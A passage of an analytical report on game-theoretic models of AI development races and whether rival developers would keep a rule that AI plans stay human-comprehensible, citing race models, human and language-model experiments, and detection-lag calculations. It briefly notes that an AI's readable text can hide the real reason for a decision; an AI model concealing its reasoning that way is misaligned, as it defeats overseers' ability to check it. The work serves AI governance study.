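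A follower that is far enough behind may also have no reason to challenge the leader. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the follower no longer challenges even a completely safe leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races between states, likewise finds that a state far behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. The dangerous follower is a bitter rival close enough to win by cutting corners. The running example doesn't show this effect because it holds *a* fixed however far behind the follower is. A very weak developer could hardly take 0.12 of the total value, so an analyst should use a smaller position shift for it.

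### Adding more teams

More teams make the race more dangerous in this version of the model because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum equally likely. The next table applies their formula with a maximum of 1 and an enmity of 0.5.

| Teams | Average gap between the top two | Chance of disaster |
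|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 42% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 82% |

If the maximum capability is 2, skill matters more relative to corner-cutting, and the chance of disaster falls to 23 percent with two teams and 45 percent with five. Adding teams still increases the danger, though this can reverse when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to reduce their number.

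In the model, every team competes directly with every other, unlike real firms. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated a related race in which developers competed only with their neighbours in a network. Unsafe development became much less common when a few developers had many competitors and most had few, but giving every developer the same small number made almost no difference. The result is a reason to be careful when counting a firm's rivals, but it doesn't measure the effect of a lead, because the simulated developers differed in connections rather than capability.

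### Paying for restraint out of a lead

A leader can use its lead to be safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each extra unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If the rival would abandon every precaution to win, a lead of 0.2 lets the leader choose a safety level of exactly 0.2. An enmity of 0.5 doubles this to 0.4, because the follower also fears a disaster and will not cut its own safety to 0.

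Under the earlier assumptions, a threefold efficiency penalty delays a developer that keeps the restriction by about 5 months. A leader that started 8 months ahead could keep the restriction and still be about 3 months ahead of a rival that dropped it, but a leader that started 3 months ahead would end up about 2 months behind. A tenfold penalty would cause a 10-month delay and put both leaders behind, so whether a lead is large enough depends on the size of the penalty.

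A leader whose lead is too small for it to act alone may instead be able to share some of its value with the follower. In the running example at *a* = 0.12, suppose the leader does this as long as both keep the rule. The follower needs at least 0.01 to make restraint as good as defecting alone. The leader would rather defect if it had to share more than 0.03, so any amount between the two makes mutual restraint stable again.

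At *a* = 0.14, the follower needs 0.025 and the leader can give only 0.015, so no payment works. Payments can work only up to *a* = 0.133, the same limit as for equal rivals. A payment can therefore stabilize an agreement that fails because shares are unequal, but not one that equal rivals would also break. Even with a payment, the rivals still need to trust each other, because mutual defection is also stable at *a* = 0.12.

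The follower also has to believe that the payments will continue. In *The IAEA Solution*, another preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) point out that a leader far enough ahead no longer has to fear its rival and so has no reason to keep paying. A follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. Stafford and Trager propose that the leader instead share some of its discoveries if the follower gives up one dangerous line of research. These discoveries keep the follower competitive, so it can credibly threaten to start racing again if the leader stops sharing.

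Stafford and Trager take as their precedent the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and received help with civilian nuclear technology in return. They find that when the prize for coming first is very large, such a deal prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too large nor too small. If AI plans had to be comprehensible to humans, the leader might share plans its staff already understood. This would spare the follower some of the months of study that make the restriction burdensome, but it would also narrow the lead.

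Another option is to make losing less painful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which every firm commits, before anyone wins, to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less, so losing matters less to the follower, which has less reason to cut its safety.

With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, if each firm thinks donating the prize is 30 percent as bad as a disaster, Bova and colleagues' formulas imply that a pledge of 68 percent of the prize is just enough to make the leader completely safe. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.80, despite the donation, because its system is now certain to work. The follower's rises from 0.20 to 0.64. A leader already far enough ahead to be completely safe would only lose what it donates. Bova and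 colleagues also acknowledge that a firm with such profits might become powerful enough to escape its promise.

### People in an experimental race

These models assume that players calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see who is ahead. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more that round, whatever the other player did.

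The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it. But the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

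Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected a maximum risk of 90 percent to produce more Safe choices than one of 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

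The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the results from the other two. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference between groups is hard to interpret because they took part at different times and differed in makeup. South Africans were 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the regressions, which controlled for nationality and covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

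The rules help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize. Taking the rival's half is like a position shift of 0.5 in the running example. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that one choice would carry only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and it would raise the player's expected earnings to about 99 units.

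The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if their rival had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of advantage lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again, so people who had gained a lead by taking risks did not seem to become cautious.

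Players who were behind also had a reason to choose Unsafe that real followers would lack. Only a winner or a player who tied could suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose could collect the higher round payments without risk. In a shared disaster, the loser would suffer too. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to defection by defecting than that followers defect first.

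### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, the same two researchers and a larger group had seven language models play the game in two-player races (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, *Humans Are More Diverse*). Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 percent, came close to the human average of 56 percent, but individual people differed from each other far more than repeated runs of any one model did.

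Pham and colleagues looked at the effect of position in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 percent when it was last. That fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as strongly inclined to take risks, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. They think the reversal probably reflects how players became leaders, since each Unsafe choice moves a player further ahead. The same problem affects any attempt to learn from real companies whether a lead makes them careful, because a company may be ahead as a result of being careless.

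The models' choices are poor evidence about what firms would do. Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so the results depend heavily on how the researchers describe the executive. It is also unclear how well the models followed the race. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. That model was not one of the seven, and Pham and colleagues did not report the same check for those seven. Their game also leaves out shared harm, regulation and communication between rivals, all of which affect whether a firm would keep a comprehensibility restriction.

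### When the leader has more reason to defect

In the running example, the follower is more likely to defect partly because of two assumptions. One is that a lone defector takes the same share of value whichever developer it is. But a leader with more customers and computing power might gain more by defecting alone. If the leader could take 0.18 this way and the follower only 0.10, the leader would get 0.585 from defecting, compared with 0.57 from mutual restraint, and the follower would prefer to keep the rule.

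The other assumption, that the leader keeps its 0.6 share while both obey the rule, may be wrong. The developer with the strongest system is likely to have the most plans that people can't follow, so the restriction may slow it down more than its rival. Plans that people understand are also easier to copy. Once physicists had grasped why the extra ring improved the LIGO design, any other team could have used the idea.

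Suppose restraint gradually evens out the shares, so that each developer gets half of the value. The follower then gets 0.475 from mutual restraint instead of 0.38 and has no incentive to defect at *a* = 0.12. The leader also gets 0.475, but it could get 0.54 by defecting while it is still ahead, and it would defect at any position shift above about 0.033. Mutual restraint now beats mutual defection by 0.215 for the follower but only 0.085 for the leader, so the leader has more reason to resist a pause.

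A small loss of the lead can change which developer defects. At *a* = 0.12, the leader defects if it expects its share under the rule to fall below about 0.57, and the follower defects if the leader's share stays above about 0.59. Between these values neither would break the agreement, because a slight loss of the lead has the same effect as the payment described earlier. Nobody could forecast market shares that precisely, so an analyst who knows only that one developer is ahead can't tell which of them will defect.

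A lead that shrinks for other reasons has a similar effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, its safety falls to 0.4, even though the follower has broken no rule. Stafford and colleagues add that a leader may use a risky technology early to stop its rival from cutting corners first. A leader that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's could consider this the responsible choice.

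Fear of losing first place can also change how much danger a leader will accept. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if they would otherwise lag behind a rival. In the running example, the leader already accepts a 25 percent risk of disaster when it defects alone, and with evened-out shares it gains only 0.065 by doing so. A penalty slightly larger than that would keep it in the agreement. Paying the follower to show restraint would not help, because the follower already wants the rule and the payment would give the leader another reason to leave.

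## Extending the choice over time

The analysis so far assumes that each developer chooses only once whether to keep the comprehensibility restriction. Real developers choose again with every model they train, and can respond to what a rival did last time. A developer that gains by dropping the restriction today may lose more later if its rival then drops it too, so assuming a single choice can understate how stable restraint is. It can also overstate that stability, because a lead gained in one round may carry over into the next.

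### Restraint under the threat of retaliation

Suppose the two equal developers in the running example face the same choice in every period, and *R*, *T*, *S* and *P* are the payoffs for one period. Both use grim trigger, a strategy of keeping the rule until the rival drops it, then dropping it forever. Let *δ* be the weight a developer puts on a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now. It depends on the developer's patience and on the chance that there is a next period.

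Keeping the rule forever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Defecting brings *T* once and *P* in every later period, which is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Restraint is at least as good when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

At a position shift of *a* = 0.30, *T* is 0.60, *R* is 0.475 and *P* is 0.325. Defecting gains 0.125 now and loses 0.15 in every later period, so restraint can be sustained if *δ* is at least 0.45. In a single choice, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a developer would gain by defecting even if it trusted its rival to show restraint. In the repeated game, a developer that discounts next year's results by 10 percent has reason to show restraint if there is only about a 51 percent chance that the contest will last another year.

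*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with AI partners, uses the same condition. It also notes that mutual defection is an equilibrium of every repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, much as in a stag hunt.

The required confidence can be calculated as before. Suppose a developer is choosing between grim trigger and always defecting, and thinks its rival will use one of the same two strategies. If the rival always defects, grim trigger loses 0.175 in the first period, because the developer gets *S* instead of *P*. If the rival also uses grim trigger, the developer gains 0.15 in every later period by using it too, but forgoes the 0.125 that defecting would have gained in the first.

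| Weight on the next period, *δ* | Required confidence at *a* = 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 13% |

A patient developer can reasonably try keeping its AI's plans human-comprehensible even if it mostly distrusts its rival, because it risks one bad period for the chance of a long run of better ones. But real rivals may forgive a defection instead of retaliating forever, and a developer that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep its plans comprehensible.

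### When retaliation comes too late

The threat works only if the rival can still punish a defection after it happens. Suppose both developers know which generation of models will decide the contest. Nobody can punish a defection in that generation, so both defect in it. Restraint in the previous generation then earns no reward, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. Uncertainty about which generation will be decisive prevents this, but only if the end seems distant enough. If the current generation has a 60 percent chance of settling the contest, *δ* can't be higher than 0.40, which is too low to sustain restraint at *a* = 0.30.

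A lead that outlasts the retaliation has a similar effect. Suppose the defector keeps a third of the 0.30 it took, even after its rival drops the rule too. It then gets 0.39 in each later period instead of 0.325, and the weight needed for restraint rises from 0.45 to 0.60. If it keeps two-thirds, the required weight is 0.86. If it keeps more than about three-quarters, no weight is enough, because it does better under mutual defection with that lead than under mutual restraint. A drug patent could easily have this effect.

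Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated their race for a final prize, using a population of players in which more successful strategies spread. When the greatest possible risk of a setback was 10 percent, players who always chose Unsafe did best. At 60 percent, the most successful players began with Unsafe and then responded to their rival's last move. At 90 percent, the most successful players responded in the same way but began with Safe. These results assume that success strongly affects which strategies spread. The simulation matched the human players best when that effect was weak and behaviour was much more random, so these results are better evidence about the incentives than about how people behave.

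The temptation to break an agreement can grow even while both sides keep it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind. At the start of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret development to reach the leader's frozen position, but after two years it would need less than six. In Gan's example, the agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months, after which the leader would have too little time to respond. Mutual racing is an equilibrium throughout. The 18.9-month figure depends on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, but the same mechanism would affect a comprehensibility restriction, because new hardware would let a side that defects later do more with the incomprehensible plans its rival refuses to use.

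The simple formula also treats a disaster as the loss of a single period. If a disaster ends the game, a defector risks all of its future income, so restraint becomes easier to sustain. At *a* = 0.30, the weight needed with grim trigger falls from 0.45 to 0.32. Above 0.51, the developers don't need the threat of retaliation, because fear of the disaster is enough. Danger that exists whatever the two developers do, for example from a third company, has the opposite effect. It makes a next period less likely, so both developers care less about the future.

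Retaliating also endangers the developer that retaliates. A 35 percent risk of disaster in each period compounds to 88 percent over five periods. At *a* = 0.14, a developer with a weight above about 0.81 would rather keep the rule alone than join its rival in defecting. Whether rivals would race forever therefore depends on how the danger compares with the profits from racing.

### A race against a moving safety threshold

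In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use a model of two firms to make that comparison. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a race), and can change it at any moment. Its capability rises at the speed it chooses.

A safety threshold, representing what safety research and institutions are ready to handle, also rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment. The hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, stays the same or rises as the firm moves further past the threshold. If the firm pauses, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

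Before a disaster, a firm with capability *A*<sub>own</sub> facing a rival with capability *A*<sub>rival</sub> earns profit at the rate

*e*<sup>*αA*<sub>own</sub> − *βA*<sub>rival</sub></sup>

where *α* is the gain from the firm's own capability and *β* is the harm from its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume that *α* is larger than *β*, so if both firms advance equally, both earn more.

Now suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If they race, their profits grow at the rate *α* − *β*. If they pace, moving together along the threshold at speed *g*, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*), without danger. Racing therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to the growth rate of profits, and both firms prefer pacing if the hazard from racing exceeds this gain.

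A firm that slows down alone loses (1 − *g*)*α* in growth from its own capability, while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. Against a rival that always races, slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*. This cutoff is higher than the one for slowing down together by (1 − *g*)*β*, the harm each firm is spared when its rival slows down too.

The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard under which racing forever from the threshold would be worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard. Comparing the effective hazard with the cutoffs gives three regions.

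- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable. A firm that races can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it won't accept the lower payoff from pacing.
- Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, only pacing is stable, because even a firm facing a permanent racer would sometimes gain by slowing down.

The next table sets *α* at 2 and *β* at 1. Fudenberg and Koh's examples with these values use a discount rate of 3 per unit of time. For a firm that discounts profits at 30 percent a year, one unit is therefore ten years, and a hazard of 0.5 per unit is about 5 percent a year.

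| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Only racing | Racing or pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Hazard below 0.5 (5% a year) | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 (10% a year) |
| 0.9 | Hazard below 0.1 (1% a year) | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 (2% a year) |

When safety progress is faster, firms give up less by holding back, so a smaller danger is enough to justify restraint. If the hazard is 0.3 everywhere beyond the threshold, the firms will race when *g* is 0.5 and pace when it is 0.9. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also keeps racing firms closer to the threshold, where the danger is smaller. Racing can then remain stable even when *g* is almost 1.

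The pacing strategy in these results does not require firms to remember past behaviour. A firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and the leader decides whether to wait for it. Fudenberg and Koh also consider grim trigger, in which any departure from pacing starts a permanent race. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, this strategy can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. Patience matters less than in the running example because a rival responds the moment a firm speeds up, so the defector has no period of profiting alone. Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden.

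Cooperation in the model isn't always safe, either. In some cases, both firms can do better than pacing by agreeing to periods of risky development by one firm at a time. Two firms that trust each other could therefore choose a more dangerous arrangement than a regulator would.

### Whether the leader should wait

Between the cutoffs, a firm that is slightly ahead has to guess what its rival will do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *g* is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the follower is at 0.10. If the leader moves with the threshold while the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time, or two years on the scale above.

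If the follower then keeps racing and the leader has to race too, the leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced immediately. The leader had two safe years while it waited, but it lost its lead, so it gains nothing by waiting when its rival always races.

If the follower slows down after catching up, the model's formulas give the leader about 0.370. Waiting therefore risks a loss of about 1.5 percent for a possible gain of about 7 percent, and is the better choice if the leader is at least 17 percent confident that its rival will slow down. Trust is a much smaller obstacle here than in the running example's harder stag hunts, because the leader loses only a small advantage and faces no danger while it waits.

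The leading firm also prefers to keep racing if it starts too far beyond the threshold, because pausing then means a long wait under continuing danger. With two equal firms, the same *g* and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the threshold, they reach that point after about 15 months of racing on the ten-year scale. Restraint that was stable at the threshold is then no longer worthwhile for either firm, even if they trust each other completely.

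### Human understanding as the threshold

Fudenberg and Koh write about pacing in general, but their model can be adapted to comprehensibility. The threshold stands for the most capable system whose plans people can still follow, and *g* is the rate at which human understanding of plans improves. A developer that keeps the comprehensibility rule advances at *g*, so it gives up 1 − *g* in speed. In this interpretation, better tools for explaining plans reduce the speed lost to the rule and also lower both cutoffs, so developers may keep the rule at a level of danger they would previously have accepted.

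The model fits a permanent loss of speed better than a fixed delay. Studying one plan after another causes repeated delays, which are closer to a permanently lower speed. Less efficient reasoning causes a lag, about five months in the earlier example, that does not grow by itself. A developer whose only loss is a fixed delay may find restraint easier to sustain than these cutoffs suggest.

The model also assumes no danger below the threshold. That is optimistic when applied to comprehensibility, because readable text can still hide the real reason for a decision, as it did in the loan experiment. If following the rule leaves some danger, only the danger it removes should be weighed against the lost growth.

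### More firms, a final prize and better safety research

Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard. If they disagreed about it, restraint could fail as it did in the running example. With *g* at 0.5, a firm that estimates the effective hazard at 0.4 races, and a rival that estimates it at 0.9 races too if it knows the first firm will. The firms also care only about lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms considered wider harm to society.

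Their model has only two companies, and profits continue until a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds more companies and a prize for leadership. Each company chooses what share of its computing to use for making AI more capable, and keeps to that share while AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A company accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated hazard enough.

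With three companies in Gan's main scenario, the necessary reduction is 8.3 percentage points per month. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would require only 0.25 points, to make up for receiving the benefits later. Another 0.5 points are needed because each company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 7.5 come from the chance to win the prize by arriving earlier. The requirement is 5.0 points with two companies and 10.6 with four, so each added rival makes a company less willing to slow down.

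In this scenario, a common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe much more than one company's restraint does. If all three companies race, the chance is 75 percent. If one of them slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way, and the chance falls to 57 percent. If all three follow the rule, it falls to 6 percent.

The prize probably matters, but Gan's figures don't measure how much. He set its influence so that three competing companies would choose to spend half their computing on capability research. Removing the prize from the model before making any other change accounts for 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing it when each company already counts all the danger from its own research accounts for only 39 percent. The average of these two figures is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent in another scenario, where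 racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan's model also suggests that better safety research can make developers less willing to hold back. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and companies didn't change their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies respond by racing faster, so the chance falls only to 66 percent, and about a quarter of the safety gain is lost.

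Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite effect on firms' willingness to pace themselves because their model has a line below which development is completely safe. Faster safety progress lets firms move more quickly without crossing it. Gan's model has no such line. Safety knowledge gradually makes each advance less dangerous, so there is also less to lose by hurrying. Better explanation tools could have either effect. They make it easier to comply with a rule that clearly separates plans people understand from those they don't. But if developers merely feel safer acting on plans they half understand, the tools may encourage them to take more risks.

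Neither model lets developers choose how much to invest in safety, though Gan tests the effect of imposing larger amounts. In practice, how quickly people come to understand AI plans depends partly on how much developers spend on it. A company that publishes a better explanation tool also reduces its rival's costs, so each may wait for the other to pay for the research. As AI systems improve, they may explain their own plans better or produce plans that are harder to explain. Either change would alter *g* during the race, and rivals that found pacing worthwhile at the start might not later.

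### When a firm that stops cannot start again

The threat of racing matters only if a firm that has slowed down can speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which it can't. Two firms advance at full speed until each chooses to stop for good. Danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it disappears once both have stopped.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither will develop the technology past the point at which a firm whose rival has stopped would no longer gain by continuing. Each knows that if it stops there, its rival will stop too. But the firms may still go well beyond the point at which both would have been better off stopping.

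Under the later model's profit formula, with *α* at 2 and *β* at 1, both firms do better by stopping together once the hazard exceeds 1. But a firm whose rival has already stopped keeps going until the hazard reaches 2. The firm that stopped can't deter this because it can't return to the race, so neither is willing to stop early. When firms can restart, the threat of doing so can support restraint at lower levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* that the same threat could also sustain races beyond the old limit.

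A comprehensibility restriction is closer to the model with restarts, because a developer that keeps the rule can drop it later. Reversing a defection may be harder, because returning to readable text means paying for new training, and anything the developer gained from incomprehensible plans remains useful. If rivals know that a defection will last, they have less reason to forgive it, but retaliation is also less likely to bring the defector back.

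*Racing to Ruin* also examines what happens when a firm learns only gradually that its rival has stopped and suspects that the rival may never stop. In one example, the news takes two years on average to arrive, assuming firms discount profits at 10 percent a year. If a firm is less than about 9 percent confident that its rival is rational, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster. Between 9 and 17 percent, racing forever and stopping at once are both possible. Above 17 percent, two rational firms may still race forever, but this becomes unlikely as confidence grows. At 50 percent confidence, the chance is at most about 4 percent.

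Such a low level of trust is enough because racing in this example is extremely dangerous, with a 63 percent chance of disaster every year. At a lower hazard, firms could need much more trust. At about 8 percent confidence, the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once disappears if news of whether a rival has stopped takes an average of one year to arrive instead of three. A firm then loses little by waiting for the news, so neither wants to stop without confirmation. When news takes about half a year or less, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon see it and stop too.

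## Judging how quickly defection would be seen

A developer cannot retaliate against a defection it doesn't know about, so the defector benefits without punishment until its rival finds out. If this detection lag is long enough, even a patient developer gains by secretly dropping the comprehensibility restriction.

### Adding a delay to the repeated game

In the repeated version of the running example, the rival responded one period after a defection. Suppose it responds after *k* periods instead. The defector then gets *T* in each of those *k* periods and *P* in every later one, which is worth

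(1 − *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>)*T*/(1 − *δ*) + *δ*<sup>*k*</sup>*P*/(1 − *δ*)

Keeping the rule forever is still worth *R*/(1 − *δ*), so restraint is at least as good when

*δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

At a position shift of *a* = 0.30, the right-hand side is 0.455, as before. Let each period be a quarter of a year and let *δ* be 0.9, so that a payoff a year away counts for about two-thirds as much as one today. The left-hand side is 0.478 with a lag of seven quarters and 0.430 with a lag of eight, so restraint holds for lags of up to seven quarters.

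The next table gives the longest lag, in quarters, for other position shifts and weights.

| Position shift, *a* | *δ* = 0.8 | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 15 | 32 | 66 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.40 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

When defection moves little value, detection can take years, but at *a* = 0.40 and a weight of 0.8, the rival has to respond within six months.

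These limits apply to a developer that is certain its rival will keep the rule until it sees a defection. A developer with doubts must also consider how long it would be exploited before it noticed. If, as before, the rival will use either grim trigger or constant defection, the required confidence that it will use grim trigger rises quickly with the lag at *a* = 0.30 and *δ* = 0.9.

| Detection lag | Required confidence |
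|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 13% |
| 2 quarters | 25% |
| 4 quarters | 52% |
| 6 quarters | 79% |
| 7 quarters | 93% |

If defection goes unseen for seven quarters, an agreement is possible in theory, but only between developers that already trust each other enough to hardly need one. Cutting the lag to two quarters would let developers that mostly distrust each other try restraint.

The limit may also be shorter than seven quarters. If, after its rival responds, the defector keeps a third of the share it took, the longest lag falls to four quarters. The lag in the formula must also include the time the rival needs to respond. A rival can start acting on plans it doesn't understand the day after it discovers a defection. But if the defector's advantage comes from latent reasoning, the rival must train a new model to match it. If that takes a year, only three of the seven quarters are left for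 detection.

On the other hand, if a disaster ended all future income, fear of it would be enough to deter defection at a weight of 0.9, even without detection. But that result depends on a 25 percent risk of disaster every quarter, or 68 percent over a year, and few developers would believe the risk is that high.

Each developer's temptation to defect depends on how quickly its rival would notice, so openness on one side isn't enough. Suppose one company publishes so much that its rival would notice a defection within one quarter, while the rival could hide its own for eight quarters. Only the rival gains by defecting. The open company can work this out, and then has no reason to keep the rule either.

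### Hidden progress and the longest tolerable lag

Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their pacing model, in which two firms develop AI while a safety threshold rises at speed *g*. Each new model now stays hidden until the firm releases it, a fixed time *L* after building it. Only released models earn profits or create danger.

A firm can now race in secret while its rival keeps pace with the threshold. When the rival finds out, it races too, but by then the defector is *L*(1 − *g*) ahead and stays there, so a longer lag gives it a bigger lead. If the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the firms can sustain pacing only up to a longest tolerable lag, *L*\*. Below the lower cutoff, they cannot sustain it however short the lag is. At or above the upper cutoff, they can sustain it at any lag, because racing is too dangerous even for a firm whose rival never responds.

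*L*\* is the lag at which secret racing is worth exactly as much as pacing. With the earlier values of *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and a discount rate of *r* = 3, and a constant hazard *λ* beyond the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's equation has the solution

*L*\* = ln[(1 − *g*)(3 − *g*) / ((2(1 − *g*) − *λ*)(2 + *λ*))] / (1 + *g* + *λ*)

for *λ* from 1 − *g* up to, but not including, 2(1 − *g*). The table converts the results into calendar time in two ways.

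| Speed of safety progress, *g* | Hazard per unit of time | *L*\* | If one unit is ten years | If one unit is two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | No delay | No delay |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 6.1 years | 15 months |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 4.6 years | 11 months |

The ten-year unit, introduced earlier, applies to firms that discount profits at 30 percent a year. In that unit, a hazard of 0.9 is 9 percent a year, and racing raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent a year before its rival's progress reduces them. That is slow for an AI company. If everything happened five times as fast, a unit would be two years, a hazard of 0.9 would be 45 percent a year, and every tolerable lag would be a fifth as long. Firms that hid each model for six months could then still sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.9, but not at 0.6.

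Raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the tolerable lag about seven times as long. Even at 0.9, a firm that used the full lag would earn profits about 36 percent higher than in a level race, but the danger of the race makes that lead not worth taking. Nobody knows the hazard to within a factor of two, so we can't say with much confidence whether a given delay is short enough.

The last row shows the effect of a restriction that slows firms less. When *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a firm that paces itself gives up 30 percent of its speed instead of 50. At a hazard of 0.5, the tolerable lag rises from zero to 0.46. If *g* stands for the rate at which people get better at understanding AI plans, better explanation tools would give rivals more time to discover a defection. Developers that can't agree to more openness may still be able to save an agreement by reducing how much the rule slows them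 down.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden models earn nothing and endanger nobody, which is convenient but doubtful. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its research, which would make secrecy more profitable. The model can also cause harm while the company is testing or using it.

Rivals need to see restraint as well as defection, especially when an agreement is just beginning. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, a firm that stops can't start again. Until the rival learns that the first firm has stopped, the rival's progress cuts into that firm's profits and the danger continues. With the profit figures used above and a hazard of 3 per unit, the paper's formulas imply that a race can continue until disaster if the news takes more than a third of a unit on average to reach the rival, or 3.3 years on the ten-year scale.

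When news is fast enough, both firms eventually stop, but they develop further than they would with instant news because they wait for confirmation. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under an extra technical condition, the upper bound on the average amount of extra development shrinks in proportion to the delay.

### When being caught costs too little

Detection deters a developer only if it would lose more by being caught than it would gain by defecting. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which unsafe developers move faster than safe ones. Each step brings a small benefit, and the first developer to complete the last step wins a large prize. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its gains. At each step it may also be found out, and then it gets nothing for that round.

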